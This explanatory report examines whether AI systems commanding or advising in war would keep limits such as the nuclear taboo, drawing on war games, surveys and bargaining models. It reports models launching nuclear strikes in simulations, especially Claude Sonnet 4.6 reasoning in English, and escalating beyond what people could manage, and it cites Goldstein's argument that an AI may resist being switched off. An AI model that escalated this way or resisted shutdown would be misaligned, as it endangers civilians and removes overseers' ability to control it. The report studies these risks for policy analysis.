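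Altmann and Sauer report that both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack multiple times, including one caused by a training tape that somebody had mistakenly fed into the warning system. Each time, people checked again and found the error. They had time to do this because bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes.

But people often waste the time they have to repair a limit. Churchill ordered the bombing of Berlin the day after stray bombs fell on London, and in Morrow's data the other side usually responded to a first violation with its own within days.

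### How many exchanges can a limit survive?

Suppose each exchange carries a chance e of a mistaken breach that ends the limit, and that mistakes are independent of one another. The limit survives n exchanges with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose e, the chance that a mistake breaks the limit in any one exchange, is 1 per cent. If the two sides have 120 exchanges, about one a day for four months, the limit has about a 30 per cent chance of surviving. Machines could have one exchange per second and reach 100,000 in a little over a day. For the limit to have the same chance of surviving, e would have to be about 0.0012 per cent, so the machines would have to make such mistakes about 830 times less often per exchange than the people they replaced.

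The formula treats every mistake as final, but people can sometimes repair one. If they catch or forgive nine mistakes in ten, the chance that an exchange ends the limit falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the limit has about an 89 per cent chance of surviving 120 exchanges. If a machine makes a fifth as many mistakes as people do, but nobody has time to repair any of them, that chance is only about 79 per cent. A machine that makes fewer mistakes can therefore be less reliable than people, even over the same number of exchanges.

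The real odds could be better for machines for two reasons. First, most exchanges between drones, such as a change of course that the other side copies, could not break any important limit, so the number that could may be far below 100,000. Second, mistakes may cluster. If sun glint causes most of them, they will fall on a few bright mornings, and the limit will survive more often than the formula implies for the same average error rate. But a hundred drones running the same software could also make the same mistake at the same moment, and the enemy would find it hard to believe that nobody had ordered it.

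### When a fast answer protects a limit

In the earlier reciprocity example, an impatient side gained 2 in the month it broke the limit and lost future restraint worth only 1, so it was better off cheating. But if the gain builds up evenly over the month and the enemy responds within a day, the cheater gains only about 0.07, so a fast response can deter a side that a slow one would not. This works less well when most of the gain comes in the first minutes, as in a surprise attack on an airfield.

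All this assumes that the breach the machine detects is real. Suppose that 1 exchange in 1,000 involves a breach, and that the sensor catches 99 per cent of breaches but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other exchanges. Over 100,000 exchanges, the sensor would catch 99 of the 100 breaches and raise 999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real, so a machine that retaliated against every alarm would usually punish an enemy that had kept the limit.

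If a second sensor of the same quality has to agree, about 98 real breaches and 10 false alarms remain, so an alarm is real 91 per cent of the time. The second sensor must be able to fail independently of the first, as Petrov's radar could, because two cameras pointing the same way would pick up the same glint.

Waiting for the second sensor delays the response to a real attack. When only one alarm in eleven is real, a side should still wait unless a slow response to a real attack would do it more than ten times as much harm as a mistaken retaliation. The harm could easily be that great if waiting meant losing the whole fleet. So machine speed could strengthen a limit between forces that can absorb a first strike but weaken one between forces that cannot.

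### The fear of a flash war

In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can control it. He told 80,000 Hours that he has no good answer for how to end a war fought at superhuman speed.

Altmann and Sauer describe how such a war might begin. In a severe crisis, two swarms of armed drones operate close together, and each could destroy the other by firing first. The software must react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, so a false alarm could start a battle. Neither side can test in advance how the two swarms will interact. Altmann and Sauer note that simpler programs already get out of control this way. In 2011, the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and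 one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

The argument is strongest for drone swarms and cyberattacks. Scharre notes that AI will do little to shorten a missile's flight, so a missile exchange would still take several hours. He expects large-scale fighting to become too fast for people to manage only in 30 or 40 years, but much sooner in cyberspace. Most weapons that threaten whole cities are in the slower group. A drone battle could still endanger those cities indirectly if leaders faced hundreds of deaths and a damaged fleet before they learned how it started.

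*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, describes a war game on this problem. China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves in December 2020. After American and Japanese exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and tried to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an unmanned cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States began hunting its submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew on board. China launched a mass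 missile attack on their fleets and declared victory when the fleets withdrew.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she said that the first human deaths made it "a different game", and that the machines had escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

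RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But in the Sasakawa account, the turning points were fairly slow. The Americans misunderstood the blockade, China may have thought attacking unmanned craft was low-risk, and Japan and the United States, whose decisions were mostly human, chose to sink a crewed submarine. By that account, the game is stronger evidence that people misread autonomous systems than that those systems act too fast for people to intervene. A single game also cannot show whether the same players would have escalated less without AI.

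### Who could halt a war for both sides?

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes. Automated high-speed trading played an essential part. The fall ended after a Chicago exchange's software paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices recovered most of their losses within half an hour. Regulators then extended these pauses, known as circuit breakers, to individual shares and revised the ones that stop the whole market.

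The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests that circuit breakers are a promising model for military AI. Defense One (2015) compared the crash with Petrov's alarm and called a person in the decision-making process a "human circuit breaker".

The crash shows how programs that work properly on their own can do damage together, but the remedy would be hard to apply in war. Every order to buy or sell passed through an exchange, which could stop all the traders at once. Altmann and Sauer observe that markets have an authority that enforces common rules and international politics does not. A general can switch off his own drones, but they may be destroyed if the enemy doesn't do the same.

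Even if someone could impose a pause on both sides, the winning side would want it less, because it would see the pause as saving its enemy. Stock exchanges could also undo some of the crash's harm by cancelling thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but militaries have no similar way to reverse the sinking of a submarine.

The nearest thing war has to a circuit breaker is outside pressure. In October 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union, which armed the opposing sides, pushed Israel and its Arab enemies towards a ceasefire through the United Nations. The first truce broke down almost immediately, and the Security Council needed two more resolutions over the next three days. Great powers had enough influence to stop that war, though not quickly, but no stronger power would be there to stop a war they fought themselves.

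### Putting time back

States could still add delays to their own machines. The rule least risky for their own forces would let a machine defend itself at full speed but make it wait before attacking anything the limit protects. The warship's computer could shoot down the missile in a second and leave the enemy's crewed ship alone until a second sensor, and perhaps an officer, had confirmed what happened. States can also make waiting less dangerous by spreading out or hiding their forces, as they do with nuclear missiles on submarines.

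Direct links between the two sides would help with mistakes that have already happened. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. Military systems could send such messages automatically, perhaps faster than any president could, so that the enemy learned a drone had fired by accident before deciding how to respond. But a real attacker would send the same message, so it would need to come with a step that would weaken a real attack, such as pulling back nearby drones for an hour. Payne's games included random accidents, but no model tried to explain one.

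*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies, under which governments would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. The agreement could not stop a battle in progress, but officers who already knew how the other side's drones tended to fail would be more likely to recognise a failure.

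Human approval at important thresholds is the remedy governments favour most. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and Brookings argues that this rule should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons. But approval is useful only if the person has time to refuse. Wiley (2018), an American submarine commander, imagines China and the United States stumbling into a war that kills millions in under two hours. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, and human leaders authorise the nuclear strikes.

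Each side gains in battle by being the first to drop any of these measures. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect autonomous systems to have a competitive advantage over those that keep humans in the loop. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. In RAND's game, Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and, according to the Sasakawa account, lost the initiative to China. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, so governments may be most tempted to remove the delays during a crisis.

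Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would accept limits on how swarms interact, because states would have to give up too much military capability. They prefer a treaty that bans weapons from selecting and attacking targets without human control. Each weapon would keep a secure record of the data it exchanges with its operators, which inspectors could examine after a suspected violation. These records could expose cheating or help an honest government prove that a breach was a mistake, but only after the shooting had stopped.

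The incentive to drop a delay is weaker for some decisions than for others. Scharre points out that a state which thinks automated nuclear launch unwise has no reason to adopt it because a rival has. By refraining, it protects itself from its own mistakes, whatever the rival does. The same reasoning applies to any retaliation that a state could carry out just as well an hour later, such as a raid on a distant city. It does not apply to drones within range of each other, where a delay of even a second may determine which side still has any.

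Speed could also help people question an alarm. Scharre would not trust an AI to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack, because nobody has data on real attacks to train or test it with. He would consider a system trained to find reasons to think an alarm is false, which could check within seconds whether someone had loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket. Petrov had to think of his own objections while a screen flashed a launch warning.

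## Could AI decision-makers recognise common limits without a shared history?

Stanislav Petrov doubted the missile alarm in 1983 partly because he expected an American first strike to involve many more than five missiles. Enemies who keep a limit rely on similar guesses about each other, and precedent makes the guessing easier. If neither side used gas in the last war, each can expect the other to notice its use in this one and treat it as a serious step. After enough years, leaders may stop considering breaking the limit.

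Because AI systems have no past wars to look back on and no lives to lose, some writers expect them to overlook limits that matter to people, or to act in ways that a human enemy misreads. But today's models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about those limits.

### How people drew the nuclear line

The nuclear taboo is a limit that grew partly out of precedent. Tannenwald defines it in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She means the belief that first use is wrong, not the fact that nobody has done it since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she argued that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation for that fact.

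Schelling thought people mostly find such lines ready-made. Tannenwald replies that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons "had to be created". In an August 1945 poll, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, according to Stanford News (2017). The war had left two precedents for judging the new weapon. Air forces had bombed cities throughout the war, which suggested that the atomic bomb was simply a bigger bomb. But armies had mostly not used gas, although it had worked in the previous war. American officials played down reports of radiation sickness, apparently because they worried that people would compare the bomb to gas.

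President Truman kept atomic bombs out of military custody, and in 1948 a United Nations commission classed them with chemical and biological weapons. The Eisenhower administration then tried to reverse the trend. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that they must "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons", and a year later NATO adopted plans to use small nuclear weapons first against a Soviet conventional attack. Meanwhile hydrogen bomb tests were spreading fallout around the world, and a protest movement grew in response. By 1958 Eisenhower was saying that world opinion was more powerful than the new weapons.

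Tannenwald judges that the nuclear taboo had largely prevailed by the early 1960s, about fifteen years after Nagasaki. She also finds that Eisenhower and Dulles never shared it. They held back partly because they expected other people to be appalled. A decision-maker can therefore observe a taboo without sharing it, and an AI commander that gave weight to other people's reactions might also hold back.

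Her account is mainly about the United States, and she accepts that other countries may not have absorbed the taboo to the same degree. *AI Arms and Influence* adds that the taboo may look robust only because every crisis that people can study ended without nuclear use.

### How deep does the taboo go?

Surveys suggest that many Americans would accept nuclear use in some circumstances. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found only a weak aversion to it. Support rose sharply when a nuclear weapon was better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) described a hypothetical war with Iran that posed a dilemma like Truman's in 1945. According to Stanford News, 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

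Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, gave a similar scenario to 2,957 American adults in 2024. In the scenario, the United States would win the ground war anyway, but a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner. Each group read a different forecast of American deaths if the ground war continued.

| Forecast of American deaths in the ground war | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Prefer a strike killing 2 million civilians |
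|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Even when the forecast was only 100 American deaths, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike. People with punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose one. Support for killing 2 million people was well below the 60 per cent that Sagan and Valentino reported, perhaps because people approve of a strike more readily than they prefer it to the alternative.

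Americans are not unusual in this. Lawfare describes surveys in the United States and India in which support for nuclear use ranged from 37 to 54 per cent. None of the targets in those scenarios had nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence about wars between nuclear powers. Survey participants also carry no responsibility for their choices, and the RAND and MIT games suggest that people who feel responsible are more careful.

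In surveys by Press and colleagues, Americans who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. An AI could weigh that reason without feeling any horror. But if presidents hold back partly because they expect public outrage, an accurate AI adviser might weaken that restraint by telling a president that half the country would support a nuclear strike.

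### Minds without fear

*The danger of AI in war*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that people have a reason to negotiate because they want to survive, and that AI lacks this instinct for self-preservation. It also cites war games in which models escalated more readily than people. Comparisons between people and models have had more mixed results than that, but the argument about survival does not depend on them.

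The simplest version of the argument concerns deterrence. Suppose breaking a limit would gain a state 10 and carries a 20 per cent chance of retaliation. A leader who counts retaliation as a loss of 100 expects to lose 20, which is more than the gain, and holds back. A machine that counts it as a loss of 40 expects to lose only 8 and goes ahead. The enemy can be fairly confident that a president does not want his capital destroyed, but it may not know how heavily a machine weighs that loss. It could therefore misjudge what will deter the machine, which is as dangerous as the machine giving retaliation too little weight.

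However, a machine does not need a survival instinct to protect a country. Its instructions could tell it to count the loss of a city as a catastrophe, though an enemy would have to believe that it had such instructions. The wish to survive also does not always favour restraint, as Germany's rulers showed in 1917 when they gambled to keep their positions. Besides, advanced AI would probably not be indifferent to its own fate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that a system with almost any goal can pursue it better if nobody switches it off, so it may resist being switched off. That would give it something to lose, but it might also make it harder to control.

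In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne worries that the nuclear taboo may rest on gut reactions to images of Hiroshima, while models reason about nuclear war in the abstract. Models in his tournament discussed tactical nuclear weapons as an extension of conventional war.

Touchent's experiment partly answers this question. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a state that was already winning easily, and Touchent varied the language the model had to reason in.

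| Language of the question | Language of the reasoning | Runs with a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

In the main experiment, which left the language of reasoning open, 80 per cent of Sonnet's Japanese answers for this scenario mentioned moral costs or human suffering unprompted, compared with 43 per cent of its English answers. Among the English answers, it launched in 1 of the 13 that mentioned them and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The model seems to have inherited some human revulsion from its training texts, even though it has no body to fear for.

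Touchent suggests that Japanese carries the memory of the atomic bombings in its vocabulary, for instance in a prefix that marks people, pianos and trees as survivors of the bomb. That can't be the whole explanation, because no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and Sonnet also never launched when this scenario was in French. Touchent also chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, so those counts are exploratory. Some models, such as GPT-5.2, showed little sign of this inheritance, and an enemy would rarely know which language a model was reasoning in.

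### Would both sides see the same lines?

Goldstein argues that a war between humanity and AI systems with broadly human abilities and goals of their own would be hard to limit, because both sides would need to recognise the same limits and have something comparable at stake. An army that spares the enemy's civilians expects the enemy to spare its own. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. Biological weapons might not affect them. People could not easily retaliate in kind if the AI systems broke a limit, so neither side would have much reason to adopt it.

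He models the problem as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. The table shows one side's payoffs, multiplied by ten.

| | The enemy fights a limited war | The enemy fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| This side fights a limited war | 4 | 0 |
| This side fights a total war | 3 | 1 |

Suppose limited war is worth 4 to each side if the enemy also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, while total war is worth 3 if the enemy holds back and 1 if it doesn't. Both sides do best if both hold back. But if a side puts the chance of enemy restraint at q, it can expect 4q from limited war and 1 + 2q from total war, so it should hold back only if q is above one half. A side that would prefer a limited war will abandon it if its estimate of q falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

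Most of the missing symmetry would return if AI systems fought on behalf of states. An AI commander working for China and one working for the United States would each have cities, soldiers and borders to protect. But if one side had robots on its front line and the other had people, a limit on killing soldiers would protect only the side with people.

Goldstein's arguments about information apply more directly to states. He notes that test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war, and that AI systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. Nobody would have a record of how AI forces fight until they had fought a war. People may also be overconfident, since many assume that machines will always obey. Human enemies misjudge each other too, but they can usually study each other's earlier wars. Goldstein recommends designing AI systems to analyse information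 more as people do, so that both sides can more easily reach similar estimates.

### Knowing a line and keeping to it

Whether a machine understands human limits involves several questions: whether it knows that people treat nuclear use as a threshold, whether it expects its enemy to respect that threshold, and whether it is disposed to respect the threshold itself.

Models clearly know about the threshold, since they write about it fluently, but those in Payne's tournament drew their own firm line only at all-out war. There is much less evidence about what models expect from others. Those in the tournament often mistook one another's accidents for deliberate attacks. In Goldstein's game, such a mistake is enough to break the limits on a war that both sides want to keep limited.

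The evidence on disposition is the most discouraging, because disposition varies with the instructions, the language and the model. Models also lack a common view, even though they learn from much the same human record. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs. On questions of escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs differed by more than chance would explain, but no pair did on whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons. The test does not measure the size of each difference, but the results suggest that models agree less about when to escalate than about whether more countries should have nuclear weapons.

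People show a similar gap, since most participants in the nuclear surveys presumably knew that nuclear weapons were special and many still chose them. But human leaders also have decades of evidence about how their counterparts have behaved.

### A reputation that expires

A reputation is useful only if it predicts what the decision-maker will do next. Suppose a model has kept to a limit in all four crises it has faced. By the usual statistical standard, it could still breach that limit in as many as 53 per cent of crises. Forty crises without a breach would rule out a breach rate above about 7 per cent. But developers release new models every few months, and if each version has to build its own record, an enemy may never see the same version handle more than a handful of crises.

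A model's successor may behave quite differently. An enemy that knew only that Claude Sonnet 4 stopped short of all-out war in Payne's tournament could not have predicted how readily Sonnet 4.6 would launch in Touchent's experiment.

Human leaders are replaced too, and a new president can reverse a predecessor's policy. But most of the officers, diplomats and allies stay, and the new president has usually spent years in public life. To help a new model inherit the old one's reputation, a government could test it on the crises the old model faced and publish both models' answers, although the enemy would have to trust that the tested model was the one in use. The government could also keep the old model in service, but it would then fall behind rivals with newer models.

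Two enemies that ran the same model could predict each other unusually well, but this would help them keep to limits only if the model was inclined to hold back. In Goldstein's game, a copy that would attack under pressure, and expects the other copy to reason the same way, should attack first. Two copies of Claude did much the same in the tournament. Rivals are also unlikely to choose the same model, and would give it different instructions if they did.

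### Could treaties or practice replace history?

The nuclear taboo took about fifteen years to establish, a period that included the Korean War and several crises in which American leaders considered using the bomb. Treaties came mostly at the end. The ban on testing in the atmosphere dates from 1963, and in 1967 the United States first accepted a legal restriction on where it could use nuclear weapons. These agreements strengthened a limit that many people already respected. A treaty about machines might have to set a limit nobody had yet tested, for example by deciding whether sinking an uncrewed ship counts as an attack on the fleet.

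Explicit agreements could still save time. Goldstein revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists", which would show an enemy in advance what it would lose for each act. In a war between humans and AI, a list might match the loss of a given city with the loss of a given computing centre. States could list how they would respond to attacks on drones, satellites or crewed ships. The drawback is that a list also helps the enemy judge which attacks are worth the retaliation, and a taboo is strong partly because leaders do not make that calculation.

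Simulated wars could provide experience much faster than real ones. Tannenwald describes how repeated non-use of nuclear weapons, whatever the reasons for it, can turn into a convention and then an obligation. Rival governments could let their models play a million crises against each other and see which limits emerged. The result would depend heavily on how they scored the games. Playing under the rules of Payne's tournament might teach models that tactical nuclear use is normal. Rivals would also have to agree on the scoring and reveal how their models fight, and playing more games would not correct a mistaken assumption built into the simulation.

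Simulation would also leave out much of what restrained Eisenhower. Voters, allies and protesters made nuclear use politically damaging even for leaders who did not personally object to it, and games between machines would not recreate that pressure. Governments could instead build existing human limits into their systems' instructions and training, so that the machines would not have to discover limits themselves. The enemy would then have to judge from a short record whether that training had worked.

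## Would an AI that detected a decisive advantage still hold back?

An AI's training to keep a limit would be tested most severely if the AI found a way to win the war by breaking that limit. A decisive advantage is a lead that lets one side win outright before the other can respond effectively. Fear of retaliation is the usual reason for restraint, and a side with such a lead no longer has that reason. Human leaders in that position have not always held back. In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it used two of them on Japan, which could not reply in kind.

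### A promise the stronger side cannot make

In the standard account of war as failed bargaining, uncertainty about the enemy often causes the failure. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when both sides are fully informed.

Suppose A and B share a territory that yields 100 a year. Each year's income counts 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, so all the income from now on is worth 1,000. A war would destroy a tenth of that, whoever won. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 630 to B (70 per cent of the remaining 900). But A is growing, and from next year B's chance will be only 40 per cent.

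To keep the peace, A could give B all of this year's income of 100. From next year, A could get 540 by fighting, so it would never accept less. That leaves B at most 460, worth 414 today. B can therefore count on at most 514 from peace, which is less than it expects from a war now, so it attacks. Both would do better if A could commit to paying B 650 over the years. A would keep 350, instead of the 270 it can expect from a war now. But once A was stronger, it would have no reason to go on paying.

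With these numbers, B attacks if its chance of winning will soon fall by more than about 16 percentage points. If the coming fall is smaller, A could still offer B enough to keep it from fighting. Powell's general condition is that war breaks out when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

Powell finds the same problem when attacking first brings a large advantage, because a state that chooses to talk gives its enemy the chance to strike first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the choice as striking first or letting the advantage pass to the opponent. The problem can also arise over territory that is a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

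Limits inside a war can fail for all these reasons. If a surprise attack on the enemy's ports would cripple its navy, each month that a side spares them gives the enemy another chance to attack first. A limit that protects data centres could work like a concession on the Golan Heights, because it gives the enemy's AI time to improve. Goldstein applies similar reasoning to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that are growing stronger.

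### When restraint stops paying

In the earlier example of reciprocity, restraint is worth 1 a month, unlimited war is worth nothing, and a breach brings a one-off gain of 2 on top of that month's 1. Each month counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. In total, keeping the limit is worth 10 and breaking it is worth 3.

Now suppose that a breach also has a chance q of winning the war outright, and that victory is worth 3 a month for good, starting the following month. Victory is then worth 27 in total, and breaking the limit is worth

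3 + 27q

Restraint fails once this exceeds 10, which happens when q is above about 26 per cent. A side can therefore do better by breaking a limit even when the attempt would probably fail.

The side that is behind has its own reason to break the limit. Suppose its chance of winning outright is 15 per cent, so that a breach is worth about 7 and restraint looks better. But suppose the enemy also has a chance p of breaking through next month and winning, which would leave this side with nothing. If the danger passes after that month, keeping the limit is worth 10 − 9p, so this side does better to break it now once p exceeds about 33 per cent. Even with no chance of winning, it would do better to break the limit if p exceeded about 78 per cent. The enemy cannot prove that it won't attack once it gains the lead, even if it has no plan to attack now.

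### False hopes of a quick victory

AI might help by giving leaders a better estimate of q. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often start when an aggressor believes it has found a quick and fairly easy way to win, frequently through new technology. In 1914 Germany counted on its railways and industry to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia. It attacked through Belgium, whose neutrality it had to respect by treaty, and this breach brought Britain into the war. Germany lost four years later, after about 10 million deaths. In 1941, after his quick victory over France, Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats.

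An adviser with no stake in these plans might have given a more sober forecast. But hopes of a quick victory sometimes come true, as Hitler's did in France in 1940. Germany's generals also acted in 1914 out of fear that Russia's army would soon be too strong to beat, and a gloomier forecast for the war in France would not have removed that fear.

Better judgement also reveals chances to win outright that people would have missed. Suppose human leaders notice half of the real chances and wrongly see one in a tenth of the crises that offer none, while an ideal AI makes neither mistake. Suppose also that both break the limit whenever they see a chance. If 2 crises in 100 offer a real chance, people break the limit in about 11 crises and the AI in 2. If 20 in 100 offer one, people break it in 18 and the AI in 20. In this example, the AI keeps to limits more reliably than people only if fewer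 than about 17 crises in 100 offer a real chance.

An AI could also create its own illusion of advantage by comparing thousands of plans, because the plan that looks best is often one whose chances it has overestimated. Suppose each of 1,000 plans really has a 10 per cent chance of winning outright, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-looking plan will typically appear to have a chance of about 42 per cent, which is enough to end restraint in the example above. Human planners who made equally large errors but compared only five plans would typically see a best chance of about 22 per cent and hold back. A careful system would correct for this, but it would need to know how large its errors were.

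An AI adviser that detected an advantage would also tempt the leader it advised. A president who would never have thought of an attack might find it hard to ignore a report that it had a 40 per cent chance of ending the war and would no longer be possible by Friday.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. American officials expected the monopoly to end. In January 1947 Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years. The United States did not attack, even though it faced the kind of decline that can lead to war in Powell's theory.

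Some American officials wanted to wage preventive war in the late 1940s. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1947 report on the atomic tests at Bikini, which recommended that the United States prepare to strike an enemy before that enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put brackets around the relevant paragraphs so that President Truman would consider them carefully, and told him that the decision was political. Preventive war never became official policy.

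The best-known public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke of being willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended attacking the Soviet Union, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that Americans kept discussing preventive war even after Truman had curbed official discussion of it.

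Truman later wrote in his memoirs that the country did not believe in aggression or preventive war. Gentile thinks Truman was projecting later ideas about deterrence onto these years, when war plans were about winning. But Gentile also finds that the American ideal of never striking the first blow made leaders reluctant to advocate preventive war openly.

The American atomic lead may also have been too small to tempt Truman. In 1949 the Harmon Report estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It concluded that the attacks would not break the Soviet people's will and might strengthen it. American planners also thought the Soviet army could overrun much of western Europe. An AI that cared only about winning might have read the same estimates and advised against an attack, so the monopoly does not show how people would behave with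 a decisive advantage. Human leaders have shown less restraint towards weaker enemies, as Italy's did in Ethiopia.

The time available for review also favoured restraint in this case. The Bikini proposal passed through a board of scientists and officers, the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defence before it reached the president. An opening that an AI detected might last only a few hours, so people would have to decide in advance whether to take it.

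### Could AI produce a sudden lead?

Powell's argument depends on a large, rapid shift in power. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe such shifts as exceedingly rare when they come from economic growth. AI could make them more common if one country's systems improved much faster than its rivals'.

In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous this would be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most kinds of valuable intellectual work at least as well as people.

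Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is the most worried. He argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and get used to negotiating. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike first, even with incomplete information. Brundage wants governments to agree on safety and security standards and to verify compliance partly by tracking the advanced chips that AI requires.

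Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone in AI at nearly the same time. They also expect a country that gets ahead to be unsure how large its lead is and how long it will last, which would make it less inclined to gamble. But the same uncertainty could frighten the country that is behind. In the example above, that country breaks the limit if it sees a one-in-three chance of an enemy breakthrough, even if the enemy is less sure of its own lead.

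Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. He notes that desperation has led states into disastrous wars, as it did Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, so the longer Japan waited, the weaker its navy would become. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He also mentions that it could take the more drastic step of leaving its own AI facilities exposed to attack, which would reassure a rival that it could punish any abuse of the lead. But the leading country would then have to give up protecting its data centres.

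Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. She would prefer fast development that rivals can observe. AGI could then help governments forecast how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and so make fewer mistakes. She admits that a state that revealed its progress could lose out to one that hid it.

Better forecasts would help in wars that begin with a misunderstanding, but Powell's example has no misunderstanding to correct. In his history of the 1930s, Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and grew more willing to fight as it became clearer that he wanted more than Britain would accept. An AI that accurately revealed an enemy's plans could also make a country more willing to fight.

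### Weapons that survive the first blow

James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a decisive advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. He doubts that even an excellent AI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

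Suppose the enemy has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is still only about 90 per cent, and one missed launcher could destroy a city.

The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon suggests decoys, stricter isolation of command systems from outside networks, and nuclear weapons hidden in advance inside the attacker's country. He also expects missile defence to fail, since an enemy could manoeuvre around it, overwhelm it or smuggle bombs past it. He says nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, though it has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States.

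This is a strong reply to fears that the first country to build AGI would rule the world. It gives good reason to expect that limits on attacks threatening a nuclear state's survival would hold, but it is weaker support for limits on smaller attacks. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory or defeat an enemy without nuclear weapons. If only one side could disable the other's command and communication systems, it might also gain a large but temporary conventional advantage. A limit on attacking satellites or ports could fail in those conditions, even between nuclear powers.

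He considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. The hidden weapons and rushed changes that preserve the ability to retaliate could also create new dangers.

### What would change the decision?

The 26 per cent figure depends on how much the decision-maker loses if a breach fails, how patient it is and how much it values victory. The table shows the figure when these are changed one at a time.

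| Change to the example | Chance of outright victory above which restraint fails |
|---|---|
| No change | 26% |
| A failed breach brings retaliation that costs 100 | 84% |
| A failed breach brings retaliation that costs 1,000 | 98% |
| Each month counts 0.99 times as much as the one before | 33% |
| Victory is worth 1 a month instead of 3 | 78% |
| Victory is worth 0.75 a month | Never fails |

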